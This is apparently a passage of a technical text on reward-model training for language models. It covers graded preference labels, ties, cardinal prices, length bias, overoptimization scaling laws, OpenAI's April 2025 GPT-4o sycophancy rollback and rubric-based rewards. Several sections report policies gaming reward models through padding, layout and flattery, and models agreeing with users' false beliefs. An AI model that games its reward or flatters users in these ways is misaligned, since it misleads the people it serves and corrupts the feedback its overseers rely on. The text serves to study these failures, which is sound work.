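Meta's Llama 2 was an early attempt to use grades in training. Its margin loss, described earlier, requires a wider gap in reward when the grader reports a stronger preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, compare it with a "scaled" loss of their own. In both, $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

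$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \, \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

$$\text{scaled loss} = -m \log \, \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the chosen answer leads by 2 points and the grader called it "much better". The ordinary loss is 0.13, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.38. The margin loss is high because the lead is below the 3 points set for "much better", so training pushes hard to widen it, even though 3 points may not be the right lead for that label. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset three times, which gives strong preferences more influence without setting a target for the lead.

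Before this study, reward models trained on ratings were hard to compare with those trained on choices, because the data came from different prompts, answers and graders. For HelpSteer2, the same people did both tasks on the same answers. They rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better answer and said how much better it was. Three to five people judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the results and tested it on RewardBench.

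| Training data | Trained from scratch | Trained first on helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 | |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | |
| Choices, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Among the reward models trained from scratch, those trained on helpfulness ratings scored 1.5 points higher than those trained only on which answer graders chose. Most of that lead disappeared when the scaled loss took the strength of each choice into account. The margin loss also used this information but brought no overall gain. The best result in the table came from combining ratings with choices under the scaled loss, so the two kinds of judgement seem to hold partly different information. The annotations also support this, since graders showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose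 answers had equal helpfulness ratings.

More detailed judgements didn't always train a better reward model. A model trained on ratings of five qualities was slightly less accurate than one trained on ratings of helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues also asked graders to explain each choice, and trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1, while a version trained to name the better answer without an explanation scored 90.0.

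These differences are small. With 2,985 test items, chance alone can shift a score by about half a point, and each score comes from the best of several training settings. RewardBench also has flaws that could favour one method over another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from NVIDIA, points out that in the benchmark's mathematics questions, correct solutions put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones put it under a heading. A reward model can score well on these questions by learning the formatting. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart.

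Human grades also needed a lot of cleaning before they were usable. Wang and colleagues measured how well graders agreed on the strength of preferences in HelpSteer2. They used a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. The raw grades had a kappa of 0.489. After the team kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where those three still differed widely, kappa rose to 0.843. Part of that increase is automatic, since discarding the grades that disagree most raises agreement among the rest.

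HelpSteer3 kept the same six levels of preference and expanded the dataset to 40,476 comparisons, including programming, science and 13 languages other than English. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, about 10 points above the previous best. The dataset was more than four times larger, and many of its graders were specialists, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of finer grading.

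The ratings may be biased by which company did the grading. Graders from one company, who handled the general, science and programming tasks, mostly rated one answer "better" than the other. Graders from a second company, who handled the tasks in other languages, mostly saw little or no difference. The multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. But Wang and colleagues also suggest that the first company may have trained its graders to give stronger verdicts. If so, "better" means different things in different parts of the dataset, and no single value of $Z$ or $m$ is right for both.

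### Are ties noise or information?

Wang and colleagues did not let the HelpSteer2 graders call a tie, to make them choose a side and look harder for differences. Even so, the average grade rounded to zero in 22% of pairs, typically because the graders disagreed. The team left these pairs out of training as too uncertain, and did the same in HelpSteer3.

Liu and colleagues argue that such pairs are useful. If two graders out of three slightly prefer A, the population is probably split, and a label near 0.5 records that. The reward model then learns to give the two answers similar scores, which it can't learn from a pair left out of training.

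In one experiment, Llama and Gemma reward models were trained on 32,768 pairs with varying shares of ties. With 25% ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. The effect on RewardBench was inconsistent. Gemma gained 1.7 points with 25% ties but lost slightly with 50%, while Llama fell at 50% and rose at 75%. With only ties, both models were useless, because giving every answer the same score then minimizes the loss.

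Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues calculated each reward model's loss against the 27-billion-parameter model's win probabilities. A model that assigns 50% to both answers in every pair has a loss of 0.69. Without ties in the training data, the loss was 1.04 for the Llama model and 6.48 for the Gemma model. Both picked the right answer more than 92% of the time, but the gaps between their scores were much too large. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. This improvement may matter more than an extra point of accuracy for a policy that trains on the scores themselves.

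### Agreement is not the same as importance

Even unbiased labels leave out how much better one answer is than the other. Under Liu and colleagues' guideline, "slightly better" refers to how many people would prefer an answer. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both pairs get a label close to 1, and Bradley-Terry gives both the same large gap in reward.

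Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use this example to argue that preference datasets collect the wrong kind of data. *Ordinal* data record only which answer is better, while *cardinal* data also record how much better, in a unit that means the same thing for every prompt. They prove that no training algorithm that uses only ordinal data can always find the policy a developer would like best.

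The proof uses two policies that differ on two prompts. The first policy gives a safer answer to a medical question, and the second writes a better birthday poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and another about the poem, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better. Their comparisons are therefore identical, and any algorithm must produce the same policy for both. That policy will be wrong for one developer, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

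This matters only if training has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others. To test this, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started. Some of these pairs may be mislabeled, though 27% seems high for that to be the only cause.

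A five-point rating doesn't fully solve the problem, since a 5 isn't worth five times as much as a 1, and a one-point difference may be trivial on one prompt and serious on another. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked graders how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If $w$ is that amount, the reward model minimises

$$(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w)^2$$

Five graders priced more than 25,000 pairs, and said this took them 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one example, a grader put a high price on getting a full answer about data structures instead of an error message, and a low price on getting a slightly more polished explanation of the nuclear family. The method assumes that a person's stated price is proportional to the improvement's real value, but nobody paid, and people often give different prices when they don't have to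 pay. The researchers divided each grader's prices by their standard deviation, which makes generous and stingy graders comparable but erases any real difference in how much they care.

The first of their three experiments used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that graders could say which policy they preferred as a whole. Training on prices favoured the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the prices reflected the graders' preferences.

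In the second experiment, a reward model supplied both the choices and the exact differences in score. Training Mistral 7B on the differences gave an average reward 50% higher than training on the choices. But the labels had no noise, and the same reward model scored the results, so some of the gain could come from answers that exploited its flaws.

The third used the real prices to train the same model. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the better answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with prices and 51.1% without. When each pair was weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs where one answer was better only in style, ordinary DPO did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%. Training on prices had shifted the model's improvement from style to substance, as the theory predicts. This is relevant to gaming because style is one of the easiest things to exploit.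 On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, training on prices raised the win rate from 3.8% to 5.9%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost most of their comparisons.

### Rankings, and judgements of part of an answer

Graders can also provide finer information without using a finer scale. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) have graders compare short recordings of simulated robots moving. The graders answer only "better", "worse" or "equal", but the researchers use the answers to place each new recording in a ranked list. Graders compare it first with the recording in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If C beats B and B beats A, the reward model can learn that C's lead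 over A is larger than its lead over B.

Ranking 100 recordings this way takes at most 573 comparisons and yields 4,950 ordered pairs. The same 573 comparisons could have covered 1,146 different recordings if each appeared only once, so the method trades variety for precision. It also assumes that preferences never form a cycle, though they sometimes do. Choi and colleagues report that it outperforms methods based on separate pairs, including in tests with added errors. InstructGPT's rankings have a similar advantage, but only among answers to the same prompt, so they don't help with the medical question and the poem.

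Another way to make judgements finer is to have each one cover less. In the robot experiments, the reward model scores every step of a movement and adds up the scores, but graders judge only whole recordings. Steps scored 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as steps scored 4, 0 and −1, so a single verdict on the whole recording can't distinguish between these two sets of scores.

Verdicts on whole answers from a language model have the same limitation. Suppose an answer about ibuprofen has nine sound sentences and one wrong dose, and loses to an answer without the error. The label doesn't show where the fault was, and the reward model can learn this only from many other answers that lost because of a wrong dose. Policy training adds a similar problem. GRPO in its usual form applies one advantage to the entire answer, so the nine sound sentences become less likely along with the wrong dose. Having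 a grader mark the faulty sentence avoids both problems, but grading takes longer.

Scores for separate parts also need a rule for combining them. If each sound sentence earns a point and the reward is the sum, the policy can raise its reward by adding sound but unnecessary sentences. If the reward is the average, the policy can raise it by leaving out anything difficult. Whole-answer verdicts have their own weaknesses, but a grader who reads the whole answer can at least notice padding.

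### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Most of the evidence for finer labels is benchmark accuracy, which matters only if reward models that score higher also lead to better policies.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested this with a harder successor to RewardBench that has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They first looked at *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship for mathematics and programming.

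In training, however, higher benchmark accuracy made little difference beyond a basic level of competence. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a policy, Tülu 3 8B, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO. The policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests before this training. The weakest reward models led to worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similar results, close to the 60.3 that the same starting model reached with DPO.

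Whether the reward model suited the policy mattered more. When the two came from different starting models, or were trained on different mixes of prompts, the policy did much worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Given these results, the gain of 1 to 4 points from graded labels in the NVIDIA and Skywork experiments is too small to predict a better policy.

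Graded labels may still be useful for training, because accuracy is a poor measure of what they add. Accuracy counts a reward model as correct whether it scores a good answer 0.01 points above a bad one or 10 points above it. Graded labels mainly improve the size of these gaps. Malik and colleagues cite a finding that training is affected by both the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores across a policy's answers.

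The "Ties" section of RewardBench 2 does measure gaps between scores. It has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and keep the correct answers' scores closer to each other than to those of the incorrect ones. The model with the best overall score, 84.1, scored 81.2 on this section, while one with an overall score of 80.5 scored 90.6. Scores on Ties were less closely related to best-of-N results than scores on most other sections. But best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so getting the gaps right could not have improved those results.

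## Why does a vague rating invite gaming?

A benchmark counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally, but some do much more harm in training than others. The policy gains little if the reward model overrates a few scattered answers, but if it overrates every long answer, the policy can raise its reward on every prompt by writing more.

Vague questions tend to cause mistakes that follow a pattern. If a form asks only "Which answer is better?" about two answers on blood-pressure tablets, a grader with a few minutes and no medical training can't check every dose. The grader can see length, headings, a confident tone and agreement with the user at a glance, and these often do go along with quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that graders fall back on length because complex answers are hard to evaluate. The reward model then learns to favor longer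 answers, and the policy learns to write them.

### How a slight preference becomes a large reward

An invented example shows the sizes involved. Suppose graders pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when it has 100 extra words. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in scores gives the reward for those words:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

If every further 100 words adds the same amount, 300 words of padding add about 1.22. Suppose the padding also makes the answer worse, by 0.5 on the same scale, because the reader has to search for the important warning. The policy still gains from it:

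$$3 \times 0.405 - 0.5 \approx 0.72$$

With a lead of 0.72, the padded answer wins about 67% of comparisons, although it is worse. Another 300 words would add another 0.72 to its lead. Graders would presumably lose patience with a 3,000-word answer about ibuprofen, but if they never compared answers that long, the reward model has no data showing this.

Training then magnifies the preference. When a KL penalty is in force, a known formula gives the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to study flattery:

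$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from that model. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers are padded, and these score 0.72 higher than the rest. The padded share rises to 19% with $\beta$ at 1 and to over 99% with $\beta$ at 0.1, even though graders favoured the padding by only two to one. Real training runs usually stop before they reach this ideal policy.

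### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the steps of this process on three preference datasets. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human graders | Upvotes on a question site | A language model |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
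| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

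WebGPT has the smallest skew towards long answers but the strongest correlation between reward and length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues studied how the reward models learned. The models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. It rose, for right and wrong predictions alike, mostly on pairs where the longer answer scored higher. Favoring the longer answer is right only 56% of the time, but this rule can apparently dominate a reward model if everything else in the data is harder to learn.

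Longer answers may often be better, so the 55.7% figure doesn't prove that the graders were biased. To find out how much the reward models had learned besides length, Singhal and colleagues replaced them with a formula that rewarded only reaching a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, judges built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one percentage point better than the reward model.

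The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't be the full explanation. The policy trained on the length formula wrote WebGPT answers averaging only 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy could write longer answers only by making them more descriptive.

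Balancing the data by length had uneven results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely fell. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons.

More recent reward models have different biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges favoured wordier answers 60.1% of the time and more structured answers, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. It traced such biases to imbalances between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where a solution's length can change without affecting its correctness. An older model rewarded wordiness, while some of the best current ones penalised it.

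Penalizing length is also a mistake when the user needs a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that two common corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that correcting one bias pushes the policy towards others. If padding no longer raises the reward, the policy may use headings or flattery instead.

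### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in hh-rlhf, a dataset of human choices between answers from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

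In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high reward.

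Crowd-workers mostly preferred corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's conversation, so they weren't being flattered themselves. They had no access to fact-checking tools, and some found well-written falsehoods convincing.

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then picked less sycophantic answers. The exchange changed what the reward model was implicitly judging, but not the scale or the training data. The result is good evidence that vagueness contributes to flattery, though it comes from a reward model rather than from people.

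Optimizing answers against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two measures of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model lowered two measures. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't have caused all of it.

Shapira and colleagues explain when training will make flattery worse. When a user believes something false, light training increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its correcting ones. The increase is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. Under heavier training, the averages are not enough to predict the result, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. A reward model that usually favours corrections can therefore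 still produce a flattering policy if it gives its highest scores to persuasive falsehoods.

Earlier studies often counted agreement with the user as a fault, though it isn't always one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader that also considers whether the user's claim is valid. The grader matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items. The researchers applied it to three datasets of human choices. In the last two rows of the table, the gap is the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share that were less agreeable.

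| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, people favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim. The pattern was reversed in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the claim was invalid.

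These results count against a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). It argues that asking "which response is better?" forces people to reduce many considerations to one choice, that this choice still reflects a preference for agreement with the user, and that no amount of preference data can fix this. Community Alignment also consists of choices between whole answers, yet it shows almost no preference for agreement. However, the three datasets differ in their graders, prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

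### How far can training push a flawed reward?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how quality falls as a policy keeps raising its proxy reward. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, always labeling the one with the higher gold score as better.

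Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then raised the proxy score by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

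$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score, which starts at zero. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

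Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn this may depend on their settings.

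They also distinguish random errors from errors that follow a pattern. If the proxy score $X + Z$ is the true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$, then choosing answers with high proxy scores brings only part of the apparent improvement:

$$\text{real share of the gain} = \frac{\text{variance of } X}{\text{variance of } X + \text{variance of } Z}$$

This is the same quantity as the reliability of a grade. With a reliability of 0.65, a proxy gain of 1 point brings an average real gain of 0.65. Under these assumptions, noise slows progress but never reverses it. For quality to fall, the proxy must have errors that get worse as the policy moves away from familiar answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. (The next section covers a theory about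 errors among the best answers.)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only cause.

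### When every answer gets the same mark

Coarse ratings cause a different problem. They can give every answer in a group the same score, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Suppose a judge gives each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and each answer independently has probability $p$ of a thumbs-up. In a group of 16, the chance that all the ratings are the same is $p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$.

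| Chance of a thumbs-up | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no guidance | under 0.01% | 3% | 19% | 44% | 85% |

The ratings guide the policy less as it improves. Even when the ratings in a group aren't all the same, they may contain little information. With 15 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, the rejected answer has an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others has +0.26. The policy learns to avoid the rejected answer, but training reinforces an excellent answer and a barely acceptable one equally. More levels help only if the judge uses them, and GPT-5 left most of a 0-to-100 scale unused in Landesberg's test.

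A reward model trained on thumbs-up data rarely produces exact ties, because its output is an estimated probability. It might give one answer 0.93 and another 0.95, even if the labels never separated good answers from excellent ones. The difference has to come from other patterns in the data, such as longer answers getting more thumbs-up, and GRPO can turn it into a strong training signal. A tie gives the policy nothing to exploit, but coarse labels may still encourage gaming when a reward model scores differences that the labels don't record.

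### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that week and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback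 had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

This is weaker evidence against thumbs-up data than it might seem. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports that OpenAI repeated the training without the thumbs data. The first account also describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of OpenAI's training, while the second describes the extra reward as new, and neither explains what was different this time.

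Having only two levels also may not have been the problem. The thumbs buttons are vague as well as coarse, and the person pressing them is often the one being flattered. On a 100-point scale, a user who enjoyed the praise could just as easily have given the response a 95.

The accounts are more informative about why OpenAI missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. The training and the user trial both relied partly on thumbs ratings, so a bias in those ratings towards agreeable answers could influence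 the training and then go unnoticed in the trial.

### What would a better form fix?

A developer can make a rating form finer, more specific or both. The table gives the likely effect of each change on the faults described above.

| Fault | A finer scale for the same question | A more specific question on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Graders favour length, layout or agreement | Remains | Shrinks |
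| Good answers tie with excellent ones | Shrinks, if graders use the extra levels | Remains, unless the question separates them |
| Graders can't tell whether a claim is true | Remains | Remains |
| Training pushes the policy towards answers the reward model misjudges | May start later | May start later |

In the invented example, a 100-point scale for "quality" would measure the bonus for length more precisely but wouldn't remove it. A question such as "Does the answer contain a false statement?" gives length less influence on the verdict. But two answers without false statements would tie, even if one is much more useful.

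Some faults would remain even if a form asked the right questions and had enough levels. Even with a separate box for truth, a persuasive falsehood would still have fooled some of the crowd-workers who judged the misconceptions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points to another source of error, the conditions in which people work. If these conditions affect a whole group of raters in the same way, the raters' judgements may shift together. They will still agree with one another, so the usual agreement checks won't reveal the bias.

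The experiments by Gao and colleagues show that overoptimization doesn't require bad labels. Their labels came from a gold model whose scores were correct by definition. The proxies still learned an imperfect copy of it, and the policy exploited the differences. With human graders, there is also a gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this gap.

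A more specific rating form can also reward the wrong behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model on a rubric that promoted it and another on a rubric that promoted its opposite. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. This gap of 3 percentage points had grown from 0.3 after 10 steps. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage flattery, and with 20 randomly chosen values the effect went in both directions.

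## Do specific criteria make a better reward than a single score?

Specific criteria should leave less room for length, layout and flattery to influence a reward. Since 2025 several teams have tested this by training the same model once with a single score as the reward and once with a list of criteria. The criteria usually gave better results, but the size of the gain depended on the information their writer had and on how the researchers measured success.

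### Rules before rubrics

Developers tried specific rules well before they wrote rubrics for individual prompts. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with a separate reward model for rules. People judged whether Sparrow had broken a particular rule, as well as which answer was better.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one broad principle could replace a long list of rules, which takes work to write. They used a method from Anthropic in which an AI model, guided by written principles, provides the feedback that people would otherwise give. The broad principle was roughly to do what is good for humanity. The largest models trained with it became harmless assistants with no stated interest in things such as power,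 but more detailed principles still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model given a short principle about doing what is "good for humanity" has to work out what that means from its training data. It may therefore favour whichever views are common there, and developers may not notice this before they release the model.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI researchers broke a safety policy into small propositions, such as whether a response contains judgemental language about the user's request. A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and rules ranked responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable based on these propositions. The choice of grader mattered a great deal, and the researchers had to revise its instructions repeatedly. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that explicit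 scoring guidelines brought an AI grader's safety scores closer to those of human annotators.

All these projects applied one standard to many prompts. Prompt-specific rubrics go further and give each prompt its own list of criteria.

### One model, five rewards

Gunjal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. For all five rewards in the table, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the rewards differed only in what else the judge read.

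| What the judge read besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The form of the reply stayed the same, so the gain of up to 12 points came from giving the judge more specific grading criteria.

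Much of that gain came from the information in the reference answer rather than the checklist format. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the plain score, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer did about as well as the reference answer alone. The paper describes even its weakest rubric as significantly better than grading against a reference, but the difference in its table is 0.3 points.

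Differences of a point or so are probably too small to interpret, since the model-written rubrics scored 37.2% instead of 35.9% in a separate experiment with what appears to be the same setup. The results therefore don't show that models write better rubrics than people. But even a fairly weak model can write useful rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues had different models write rubrics without references, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9%. The trained policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2% overall, well above the result for the plain score.

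The test itself may favour rubrics. HealthBench counts how many of the physicians' points an answer covers, and a policy trained to cover a list of points is well prepared for that, even if patients would find its answers no better. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge in both training and testing. If it gives credit for a point that an answer barely touches on, the policy can learn to touch on points, and the test will give credit for this again. (The next section covers judges' errors under the pressure of training.)

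Two results make these concerns less serious. First, the human-written rubrics should have had the largest advantage if the gain came only from matching the test's style of criteria, but they didn't. Second, Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on about 20,000 science prompts and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions with known answers. The rubric-trained policy again beat the one trained on plain scores, but the relative gain was 7% (for example, from 35% to about 37.5%), compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

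The benefit also varied with the judge. In a comparison using model-written medical rubrics, rubric-based training added 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with the 14-billion version, 0.8 with the 32-billion version and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. The gain was largest with the smallest judge, which supports Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that rubrics help small judges most, but it didn't shrink steadily as the judges got larger.

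### Why a generic rubric did worse

In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues also tried the generic rubric described earlier, in which an answer should be correct, complete, concise and useful. Policies trained with it performed worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They explain that generic criteria leave out what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes common in answers to it.

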